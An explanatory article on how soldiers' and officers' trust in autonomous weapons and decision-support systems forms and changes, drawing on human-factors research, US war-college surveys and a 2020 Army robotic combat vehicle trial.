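# How trust in autonomous military systems changes over time

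## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean for weapons?

Trust in autonomous military systems is a topic in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers study how far soldiers, aircrew and commanders count on weapons and software that do part of the job without them, how far they should, and how that changes as they train with a system, fight with it and watch it fail. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and highly automated missile defences among the artificial intelligence that the US military has long used. Machine learning, which lets software draw patterns from data without explicit programming, has since widened the range of these systems.

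People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, opens with civilian examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Both can happen with weapons. It is misuse when a missile crew lets its battery fire on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels the aircraft hostile, and disuse when a crew switches off the battery's automatic mode and then cannot keep up with an incoming salvo.

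Two further terms describe the tendencies behind such failures. Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice despite evidence that it deserves to be followed. A soldier who refuses a bad system is therefore not averse in this sense, and one who accepts nearly everything from an excellent system is not necessarily biased. Applying either term requires knowing how good the system is, and perhaps nobody knows that yet for a new weapon.

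### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

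Suppose a radar operator has seen in exercises that her system distinguishes missiles from aircraft well. Her view that it does so is a belief, her feeling that she can count on it is trust, and her plan to put it in automatic mode at the next attack is an intention. If the attack comes sooner than she expected and she has no time to change the mode, she does not rely on the system even though she trusts it.

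The definition of trust that Lee and See describe as the most widely used comes from Roger Mayer and two colleagues in 1995. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes trust an intention. Lee and See object that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other factors that lead people to act. The objection seems even stronger for armed forces, where a soldier may use a system because a superior has ordered it. If using a system were the same as trusting it, soldiers who were only following orders would be counted as trusting it.

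An experiment on US Army aviators shows how far trust in automation can diverge from reliance on it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 aviators monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time in a computer simulation. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation, either unprompted or by following a prompt that appeared when performance dipped. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70 per cent reliability and two with it set to 90 per cent. They answered a questionnaire about their general propensity to trust automation before the trials, and another about their trust in this automation after each one.

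Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust reported more trust after the trials, but neither questionnaire score predicted how much they used the automation. Their use varied with the type of task. They handed over resource management unprompted in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They followed prompts more often when they felt their workload was heavier. They used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90.

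The study had only 17 participants and involved no weapon or danger. Failing to find a link in so small a group is weak evidence that none exists, and five minutes may be too short to notice that one system errs three times as often as another. Still, the aviators' answers did not predict their reliance. Lee and See report a similar gap in earlier work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, where people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to disuse the automated one.

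### What the operator does in each kind of system

What counts as reliance depends on what the person still has to do. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so the person's decision comes before the weapon selects a target. In a supervised air defence, a crew watches a system that detects and tracks incoming objects. Depending on the mode, either the crew authorises each shot or the system fires unless the crew stops it. In the second mode, the system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the crew is watching and can intervene. A person flies a remotely piloted drone from elsewhere and decides when it fires. Decision-support software recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects.

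| Kind of system | What the person does | Relying too much | Relying too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Decides whether, where and when to activate it | Activating it where it cannot tell targets from bystanders | Holding it back where it would work well |
| Supervised air defence | Monitors engagements; authorises or stops them | Letting a wrong engagement go ahead | Stopping a right one, or staying in manual mode when automatic mode would do better |
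| Remotely piloted drone | Flies, identifies and fires from a distance | Leaving the autopilot or target tracker unwatched | Doing by hand what the automation does better |
| Decision-support system | Accepts or rejects each recommendation | Accepting wrong recommendations | Rejecting right ones |

These differences also affect what a person can learn. Lee and See use a scheme that divides automation by function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. An operator can watch automation that acquires information, such as by marking possible targets on a display, without relying on it. Automation that carries out actions can be observed only once somebody lets it act. Much the same should hold for weapons. An officer who rejects a recommended target can still check whether the recommendation was right, but one who never activates an autonomous weapon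 learns nothing about it from that decision, so mistaken distrust is less likely to be corrected.

Findings about one kind of system therefore can't be assumed to apply to another. Konaev and colleagues report evidence that trust develops differently for robots, virtual assistants and embedded software that users don't see. They also note that most of the research covers conventional automation or older expert systems, and much less of it covers autonomous systems. The field in which a technology is used may also matter. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) expected it to affect how much people trust the technology, and noted that earlier work had not compared fields within a single study. Anyone who applies a result about autopilots to weapons should explain why it would hold there.

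### Three layers of trust

The most influential attempt to sort the causes of trust is a review by Hoff and Bashir (2015). They collected research from January 2002 to June 2013 and kept only experiments in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal and researchers measured how trust, or trust-related behaviour, correlated with another variable. From the remaining 101 papers, which contained 127 studies, they concluded that variation in trust has three layers.

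Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. It depends on culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. External factors include the complexity of the system, the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk. The internal factors are self-confidence, knowledge of the subject, mood and how much attention the person has to spare.

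Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust, which comes from knowledge of a system, into two kinds. Initial learned trust forms before use, based on the system's reputation and the user's training and experience with similar equipment. Dynamic learned trust forms during use and depends on the system's performance, especially its reliability and predictability. The system's design also affects dynamic learned trust, for example by how much it shows of how the system works.

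For example, a gunner receives a new system for shooting down drones. She has always been wary of automation (dispositional), her instructors praise this system (initial learned), she is tired and under attack (situational), and the system has just missed twice (dynamic learned). A questionnaire about her trust in the system would combine all four layers into one number, but the remedy differs by layer. Better instruction might change her initial learned trust but would do little for her fatigue.

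Lee and See divide the knowledge behind learned trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Before first use, an operator knows little or nothing about the automation's performance but often has a clear statement of its purpose, which can be enough to create trust. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of purpose-based trust. Second-hand information also affects trust. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

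The layers act together, and their relative influence changes. Drawing on the model, Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues say in *Do you still trust me?* (2020) that disposition matters most before a person has interacted with the system. Once the interaction begins, a person with no earlier experience of the system has to judge it by its current performance. Researchers do not fully agree on the boundaries between the layers. Ranes and colleagues class the general propensity to trust automation as initial learned trust, whereas Gibson and colleagues and Konaev and colleagues treat such a tendency as dispositional. The second reading fits the definitions better, because a tendency that a person carries from system to system is not knowledge of any one system.

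Stephen Marsh and Mark Dibben had already distinguished dispositional, situational and learned trust in a 2003 survey of trust in information science. The idea of trust as an enduring trait goes back further, to the psychologist Julian Rotter's work on trust between people in the 1960s. Lee and See had also described a predisposition to trust, a context, and a history of interactions that feeds back into trust. Hoff and Bashir's contribution in 2015 was to organise a decade of experiments under the three headings.

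The layers are not stages that trust passes through in order. Older accounts do describe stages, and Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe two overlapping definitions of this type. In these, the operator first forms a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict the system's behaviour, and the system's ability to do its tasks correctly comes second. Muir likewise proposed that trust moves from predictability through dependability to faith, but her later experiment with Moray found the reverse order, with faith important early on. Lee and See conclude that trust develops according to the information available and follows no fixed series. This seems right for soldiers, who are often briefed on a system long before they see it work.

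### When trust decides what people do

Trust affects reliance more strongly in some conditions than in others. According to Lee and See, it matters most when the automation is too complex to understand fully and when the situation calls for responses that no procedure covers. Hoff and Bashir add that the link is stronger when operators cannot easily compare the system's performance with their own, and when they are free to choose whether to use it. Modern weapons often meet the first three conditions, but military orders can remove the operator's freedom to choose.

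Self-confidence complicates the link between trust and reliance. Operators who are confident in themselves but have little trust in the system tend to take manual control, while those with little self-confidence tend to rely on the automation. In a study cited by Lee and See, the same errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, who had a good alternative to the aid, than among drivers in a strange one. Operators may also leave a system off because switching it on would take longer than the situation allows or more effort than it saves.

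### Whether trust fits the system

More trust is better only up to a point. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse. Newer terms have since been added, and Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) include appropriate, warranted and justified trust, as well as calibration, in the key terms of their systematic review.

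Calibration describes only whether the level of trust is right, so Lee and See add two further properties. The first, resolution, is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If fog cuts a sensor's accuracy from 95 per cent to 60 per cent and the operator's trust slips only from "very high" to "high", resolution is poor, because a large change in capability has produced a small change in trust.

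Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to the right part of the system or the right moment. An air-defence system may track objects well but classify them badly. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the tracking and doubts the classification, while one with low specificity trusts both equally. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only its long-run average. People can show functional specificity at least some of the time. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. According to Lee and See, specificity depends on operators' goals and the information they get, so whether a soldier can do as well depends partly on what the display shows.

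### Three operators and 100 targets

In a hypothetical example, a decision-support system shows three operators the same 100 target identifications, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Operator A accepts them all. Operator B is uneasy about the system and rejects 40 at random, of which 36 are right and 4 are wrong. Operator C rejects 12, of which 4 are right and 8 are wrong.

Each operator can err in two ways, by accepting a wrong identification or by rejecting a right one.

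| Operator | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| C | 88 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

B's caution did catch four wrong identifications, at the price of 36 right ones. C caught eight and gave up only four.

Now suppose that a researcher asks for trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each operator's answer happens to equal the number of identifications accepted. C's 88 is very close to the system's true accuracy of 90, so C looks well calibrated, and C does perform well. A fourth operator, D, also rejects 12 identifications but picks them at random, so that 11 are right and 1 is wrong. D also reports a trust of 88 and looks exactly as well calibrated as C. But D makes 20 errors, accepting 9 wrong identifications and rejecting 11 right ones. That is more than three times C's total and twice that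 of A, who trusts the system too much. An overall trust score doesn't show whether an operator doubted the identifications that were actually wrong, which is what matters.

The totals also count the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are in war. Accepting a wrong identification may kill civilians or friendly troops, while rejecting a right one may let an attacker through. If the first error is more than nine times as bad as the second, B's random refusals beat A's blanket acceptance, because each refusal has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the worse error and a nine-in-ten chance of causing the lesser one. But in that case, an operator who can't tell right identifications from wrong ones would do even better to reject all 100.

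C avoids this dilemma only by knowing when the system is likely to err, for example that it tends to mistake farm vehicles for missile launchers at dusk. Without such knowledge, and if both errors count equally, A's policy of accepting everything is the best available, and calling it automation bias would be unfair.

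## How much trust do soldiers bring with them?

Soldiers who first encounter a system after the same briefing won't all trust it equally, partly because their dispositions differ. Researchers know more about some sources of dispositional trust than others, and few of their studies involve soldiers.

### Culture, age, gender and personality

Pak and colleagues point out that only 8 of the 127 studies in Hoff and Bashir's review looked at ageing. The main finding was that older adults comply with and rely on automation more than younger adults do. One common explanation is that working memory declines with age, which makes the automation's faults harder to notice. If so, older people may rely on a faulty system without being more trusting by disposition. The older adults in Pak's study were also about 70, so the finding is a poor guide to how a 45-year-old colonel would behave.

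Hoff and Bashir concluded that researchers had neglected national culture as much as age. Military evidence on gender is hard to find. Pak and colleagues surveyed men and women in almost equal numbers, but they compared students, cadets and older adults rather than men with women.

Researchers have studied personality more, with mixed results. Haring and colleagues found in 2013 that extraverts trusted robots more, but Salem and colleagues failed to replicate this two years later. Other work links neuroticism, a proneness to anxiety, with lower trust in automation. Attitudes to technology may predict trust better than these broad traits. Lyons and Guznov, for instance, found in 2018 that people with high expectations of automation reliably trusted it more.

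Disposition seems to have a modest effect. In a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, Hancock and colleagues found that people's characteristics were only weakly related to trust, while the robot and its environment mattered more. They warned that few studies had examined these characteristics. A 2016 meta-analysis of automated systems other than robots found a moderate relationship between people's characteristics and trust.

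### Cadets and consumer technology

Military culture, like national culture, might shape trust in automation. To test this, Pak and colleagues recruited 53 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point, 59 civilian students and 36 older civilians. Each read 16 short stories about somebody using a consumer product, such as a pacemaker, a weather radio or an online banking service. The product worked in half of the stories and failed in the rest. It also supplied information in half of them, and made a decision or acted by itself in the others. After each story, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

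Cadets and students did not differ in overall trust in the products, although the researchers had expected cadets to be more trusting and less put off by failures. The two groups also did not differ on a questionnaire about complacency towards everyday automation, but they responded to different features of the stories.

| Group | Product worked | Product failed | Supplied information | Decided or acted |
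|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Students had much more trust in products that worked than in products that failed. Cadets' trust did not differ significantly between the two, but they had far less trust in products that decided or acted than in products that only informed. Their trust was lowest, at 2.7, for medical products that acted by themselves.

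Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets treat automation as a teammate, and that military culture requires them to trust teammates and authority. This could explain why failures made so little difference. It doesn't fit well with the cadets' distrust of products that make decisions, since they would presumably let a trusted teammate make some. The researchers suggest that this distrust may arise because cadets have encountered automation in combat training, where mistakes have grave consequences. They tested neither explanation, and findings about a pacemaker may not apply to weapons. Still, a single score for each group's general trust would not have shown the difference between cadets and students.

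### The war-college survey

The most detailed evidence on military AI comes from Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the US military's future generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses, and *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the full statistical analysis. Both papers evidently describe the same survey, since the month, the colleges, the design and several of the officers' comments match.

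The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. A computer then filled in nine attributes of the technology at random:

- its platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the civilian casualties it caused
- the number of friendly soldiers it saved
- its contribution to the mission
- the regulation that applied to it
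- the other countries that had adopted it

Each officer rated nine such descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The results below are on a scale from 0 to 100, where one step on the original scale equals 25 points.

| Change in the description | Change in trust (points) |
|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +7 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +5 (weak evidence) |
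| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −9 |
| International regulation instead of none | +9 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +5 |
| Highest instead of lowest civilian casualties | −31 |

Trust did not clearly depend on the platform or on who else had adopted the technology, even when the other adopters were China or Russia. Trust was higher when the technology saved more soldiers, but civilian casualties affected it more.

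Full autonomy reduced officers' trust most when the system carried out strikes, by 12 points according to Lushenko. One officer wanted to see "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system without an accountable human. But officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those in which human and machine shared control.

The officers rated systems under international regulation 67 on average and those under US regulation 66, a difference that was not statistically significant. They seem to have cared mainly that some regulation existed, although Lushenko emphasises international oversight and some officers said they preferred it to American oversight.

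Lushenko calls the officers sceptical, which is fair compared with the automatic trust that some military planning assumes. But this doesn't mean they distrusted most of the systems they read about. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, which is slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. Systems with the highest civilian casualties averaged 47, below the midpoint. Each average covers descriptions of systems whose other attributes varied at random, so an officer might still have strongly distrusted a particular autonomous system, such as an imprecise one built for strikes.

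The ratings may also reflect moral disapproval as well as trust. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon can perform exactly as its users expect and still kill many civilians, so an officer may give it a low rating without doubting its reliability.

It is also unclear whether the survey measured trust in AI for strategic-level decisions, as the 2026 article says it did. The scenario concerned a technology used by army forces, sometimes for strikes. Lushenko's earlier account presented the results as evidence about teaming with machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

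### What the survey reveals about the officers

The survey's nine attributes describe an imagined system, what it does and who regulates it, rather than the person answering. Of the three layers, the survey is mostly about initial learned trust.

The design is a conjoint experiment, which varies many attributes at once and estimates the average effect of each. Because the computer assigned the attributes at random, trusting and wary officers were about equally likely to read about an autonomous system, so Lushenko can attribute the nine-point reduction to the description. But the average effects don't show how trusting each officer was to begin with. Suppose one officer rates shared-control systems at 80 and autonomous ones at 71, while another rates them at 50 and 41. Autonomy lowers both officers' ratings by nine points, and that average would not reflect the 30-point difference between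 them.

The data could show such differences, because each officer rated nine descriptions. Averaging each officer's ratings would give a rough measure of how much that officer trusts military AI, which is narrower than a tendency to trust automation in general. Any study of what causes these differences would still be limited by the sample of nearly 100 people. The survey's more than 800 ratings help to estimate the effect of precision or autonomy, but repeated ratings from the same colonel add little to what is known about colonels in general.

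Lushenko did find one link with the officers' own views. Those who endorsed congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by about 14 points, though the evidence was weak by the usual statistical standard. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges that month. He assigned officers to read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither. Compared with the baseline group, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight.

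The officers' trust also varied with their beliefs and education. It was higher among those who thought the United States has a moral obligation to use such technologies abroad, and among those who feared falling behind other countries in an AI arms race. It was lower among the more educated, though general education is a poor measure of knowledge of AI. Lushenko could not assign beliefs or degrees at random, so these links may have other causes. For example, trusting AI may lead an officer to believe the country is obliged to use it. Beliefs about an arms race are also less lasting than a personality trait, and might change with the news.

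The same experiment measured support for adopting the technology separately from trust in it. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko attributes this gap to military culture, in which senior leaders describe AI as decisive and officers learn to support it. Culture may thus change officers' support for AI without changing their trust in it.

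### Officers and cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the nine-attribute survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. Nearly 500 completed it, producing more than 4,000 ratings. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted military AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The article does not give the size of either difference.

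Lushenko denies that the cadets' higher trust comes from misplaced optimism, and their tolerance of errors partly supports him. A cadet who accepts more misidentified targets for the sake of the mission does not necessarily overestimate the system's accuracy. He may give the mission more weight relative to the people the system misidentifies. If so, part of what looks like greater trust is a different view of which harms are acceptable.

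This loosely resembles the finding that the West Point cadets' trust in consumer products hardly depended on whether the products worked. Both groups seem less bothered by errors than their comparison groups were. But the comparison groups were civilian students in one case and senior officers in the other, and a spell-checker's mistakes have little in common with a weapon's.

The comparison between officers and cadets also can't isolate age. The two groups differ in rank, education, length of service and experience of combat. Two explanations in particular have different implications for the future:

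- **Generation.** Today's cadets grew up with digital technology, and they might stay more trusting throughout their careers.
- **Career stage.** Decades of service might make people warier, in which case today's cadets will come to resemble today's colonels.

Surveys taken a month apart can't decide between these. Only following the same cadets for many years could.

There are reasons to doubt the generational explanation. Lushenko himself cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007, which includes most cadets of 2023, are sceptical of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which he later wrote with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens by noting that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko says he and Sparrow found that cadets can be trained to trust tactical AI under machine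 control, and that cadets may be "digital immigrants" as much as natives. Trust that comes from training is learned, so it would not count as a disposition.

Sparrow adds that being familiar with a technology does not mean understanding it. People who grow up with computers may lose unfounded fears, but they may also stop noticing real dangers. He also warns senior commanders not to assume that younger people will share their feelings about AI. The officers who decide which systems to buy may be warier of them than the lieutenants who will use them.

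All of these respondents were American. *Risks and benefits of autonomous weapon systems* draws on a survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Lushenko objects that research on Australian and Korean soldiers has been mainly descriptive and has not dealt specifically with the trust needed to work alongside machines. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers judged military AI by much the same factors as the American officers he studied. British and American officers may therefore look for the same features in a system, but they may still start with different levels of trust. Lushenko acknowledges that evidence on cultural differences in military trust is lacking.

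### Tool or teammate

The effect of people's disposition to trust may depend on whether they see the machine as a tool or a teammate. In one experiment, 118 people worked with a simulated robot that judged whether urban scenes contained a threat. The researchers told half of them that the robot used physical evidence, such as sensor readings that reveal weapons, and the other half that it read psychological cues, such as facial expressions. They expected the first description to make the robot seem like an advanced tool and the second to make it seem more like a human teammate.

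Participants rated their trust in the robot's decision for each of 24 scenes. In both groups, trust depended on whether the robot's judgement matched the signs of danger that participants could see. But several attitude questionnaires predicted trust better when the robot claimed to read people. One of these measured how readily a person trusts robots to assess threats from either physical or psychological evidence.

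A plausible reason is that most people have similar ideas of what a metal detector can do but disagree about whether a machine can recognise hostile intent, so personal attitudes have more influence on the second question. If that is right, soldiers' dispositions should matter less for a radar that tracks missiles than for software that flags a man in a crowd as an attacker. However, nobody in the experiment was in danger, and the robot was unarmed and only assessed threats.

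### Does disposition matter less after use?

Disposition ought to matter most when people know least about a system. *The more you know*, a study of automated driving by Kraus and colleagues (2019), cites Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen (2008) in saying that people's first assessment of an automated system is vague and unstable, that new information can change it quickly, and that it stabilises with further use.

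A simple calculation shows why the amount of use matters. Suppose that a wary gunner expects a new weapon to work 40 per cent of the time and a trusting one expects 80 per cent. Both watch the same engagements and average the results with their first expectation, which each counts as heavily as ten engagements. After *n* engagements, the gap between their estimates is 40 × 10 / (10 + *n*) percentage points. It is about 33 points after two engagements and 7 after 50.

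Real people don't update so neatly, but the arithmetic suggests that the influence of disposition may fade quickly with a decision aid used a hundred times a day but last for years with a missile battery that has fired twice. The arithmetic also assumes that both gunners watch the same engagements, which they won't if the wary one keeps the weapon switched off.

Ranes and colleagues found that army aviators' disposition still affected the trust they reported after about twenty minutes of use. This doesn't contradict Merritt and Ilgen, since twenty minutes is early in anyone's experience of a system. But a short demonstration may not be enough to bring wary and trusting soldiers to the same view.

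## Do troops begin by distrusting autonomous weapons?

Soldiers might be expected to distrust an autonomous weapon at first, because they have not seen it work and so have little learned trust in it. Their initial trust depends instead on their disposition towards machines, what they have heard about the weapon, and their fear that it may go wrong and kill comrades or civilians. Lushenko likewise concludes from his surveys that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines.

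Only fear reliably makes soldiers cautious about an unfamiliar weapon. Inexperience makes their trust poorly informed, but poorly informed trust can be high as well as low. Some soldiers are disposed to trust machines, and a weapon's reputation may be excellent, especially if it comes from the manufacturer. The operators in Muir and Moray's study, for instance, trusted their automation after only reading what it was for.

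Even fear may not change a soldier's opinion of the weapon, because it can instead raise the standard the weapon has to meet. Suppose a soldier believes that a target-recognition system is right 95 per cent of the time. If she thinks shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, she should act on an identification only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right, so she uses the system. If she thinks it is 99 times as bad, she needs 99 per cent, so she refuses to use it. Her opinion of the system is the same in both cases, but somebody who saw only the refusal would probably call it distrust.

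A good test of the claim would therefore question soldiers before they have learned anything from a system's faults, asking both what they expect of it and whether they would use it. The US Army has studied soldiers working with real armed robots and soldiers answering questions about imagined ones, but each study meets only part of this test.

### Twelve soldiers at Fort Carson

In the summer of 2020, the Army spent a month testing robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. According to Roque (2020), soldiers used two control vehicles based on the Bradley, a tracked armoured vehicle, to manoeuvre four robotic stand-ins built on the chassis of the M113, an older personnel carrier. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, followed the 12 soldiers from one platoon who took part. Four crewed the control vehicles.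 The other eight worked inside those vehicles in four crews, as the robots' operators and gunners.

The robots could do some of their own driving, but each had a human gunner, so they were not autonomous weapon systems. They were more like a remotely piloted drone whose autopilot can fly part of the route.

The soldiers practised in simulation and then on the vehicles before they fired live ammunition. Evaluators scored each engagement from 0 to 100, largely on how quickly the crew dealt with the targets, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. Three of the four crews together qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements. The fourth crew, the least experienced, qualified in three of its seven. Brewer and colleagues attributed this to the crew, which was slow to identify and destroy targets.

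The soldiers also rated how much they agreed that the robotic vehicle was intelligent, safe, trustworthy and autonomous, from 1 (very low agreement) to 7 (very high), with 4 as neutral.

| The vehicle is... | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below neutral, and the operators' are very low, but they all rest on very few answers. The decimals fit seven answers from operators and six from gunners. That makes 13 answers from eight soldiers, so some soldiers presumably answered twice or served in both roles. If the operators gave seven answers, all whole numbers, then the average of 1.57 and standard deviation of 1.13 that Brewer and colleagues report mean that five answers gave the vehicle a 1, the lowest mark available, one gave it a 2, and one gave it a neutral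 4.

The operators were also wary of the systems meant to show them their surroundings, such as 360-degree cameras. On a scale from 0 to 100, their trust in these averaged 26. The robots' gunners averaged 51. In the control-vehicle crews, operators averaged 52 and gunners 43. Soldiers in the same role often disagreed, with standard deviations above 30 points for all four groups.

The soldiers' behaviour seems to match their ratings. They chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training on it. Distrust is one possible reason. Another is that the robots' speed was limited in autonomous mode, partly for safety, so an operator in a hurry had reason to drive by hand even if he trusted the robot to drive itself.

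The gunners regarded the autonomous driving as a problem, although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners learned their distrust second-hand, and one soldier's bad experience with a machine can lower the trust of a crewmate who has never touched the controls. The gunners may also have seen the driving go wrong themselves.

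The trial's main weakness as evidence of early scepticism is that Brewer and colleagues report no ratings from before the soldiers first used the vehicles. By the time the soldiers answered, they had trained on the equipment and seen some of it fail. Their trust may have been low from the beginning, or it may have started high and fallen within weeks.

The result may also be peculiar to these vehicles, and one platoon's opinion of one set of prototypes is weak evidence about armed robots in general. Later the same year, an infantry company spent a month with four light robotic combat vehicles at Fort Benning, Georgia, and the U.S. Army's *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning* is enthusiastic about them. But the article is publicity and contains no measurements of trust, so it can't be compared with the ratings from Fort Carson.

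### Soldiers' answers about imagined weapons

Far more soldiers have answered questions about autonomous weapons than have worked with them. From December 2023 to September 2024, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, surveyed soldiers, most of them American, online and in person after mock battles. On one questionnaire, 88 people answered 15 open questions in writing about fully autonomous lethal weapons. On another, 140 people rated how far they agreed with ten statements about battlefield robots, not necessarily armed ones. Two much smaller groups also stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output.

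Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, and some would use one only if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger. Others were content for AI to identify, target and engage by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for tasks that do not kill, such as surveillance and detecting targets.

On the whole, the respondents supported developing these weapons. They expected them to make units more lethal, help soldiers survive and reduce their workload, although they did not regard them as teammates or as substitutes for human fighters. These answers suggest that the respondents did not begin by rejecting autonomous weapons.

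The soldiers had many doubts, most of which would apply to any new equipment. They worried about malfunctions, bad weather, battery life, lost network connections and how the weapon would handle unexpected events. Some were concerned about danger to friendly troops, harm to civilians and whether the weapon would be lethal enough. Some indicated that they would have to stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully than usual, so it would save less effort than intended.

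In their written answers, soldiers wanted a weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Some wanted 100 per cent accuracy for friendly forces and civilians. Taken literally, that means letting any number of enemies escape is better than killing one comrade. No weapon can meet that standard, and human soldiers don't meet it either. These answers show how much soldiers fear a weapon attacking the wrong people, but very little about how often they expect it to happen.

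The respondents also described what would persuade them. They wanted to know how the weapon distinguishes friend from foe, and how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions. Those who would make the decisions asked above all to try the weapon themselves in varied and difficult conditions. Failing that, they wanted accounts from soldiers who had done so and test results from people with no stake in the outcome. In terms of the three layers, they lacked learned trust and wanted evidence that could build it, which suggests that they did not have a fixed aversion to machines.

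Mezzacappa and colleagues summarise the answers without giving scores for each question, so readers cannot tell what share of the soldiers answered "never". They also acknowledge that their questions should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and that many answers were abstract speculation. Such opinions may change soon after soldiers encounter a real weapon.

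### Was the distrust at Fort Carson a mistake?

The machines at Fort Carson probably did not yet deserve much trust, so an operator who gave the vehicle a 1 for trustworthiness may have been right. Faults in the vehicles' displays made it harder for crews to follow what was happening around them. Many features were still under development, and Roque reports that not all of the technologies were ready for use in the field. In the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's work on new combat vehicles, predicts that robots will one day go into the most dangerous places first, but adds, "We're not there 100% yet."

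Three crews shot well with a system they rated poorly, but their gunnery scores are not evidence that the autonomous driving deserved more trust, because the crews did much of the work by hand, including steering. To find out whether the soldiers' caution hurt their performance, the Army would have had to send the same crews over the same course with the automation switched on.

The spread of the ratings gives more reason to suspect that trust was poorly calibrated. Soldiers in the same role used the same kinds of camera and display but differed widely in how much they trusted this equipment. Unless some vehicles were much more reliable than others, some of these soldiers must have trusted the equipment too much or too little, even if the average was about right.

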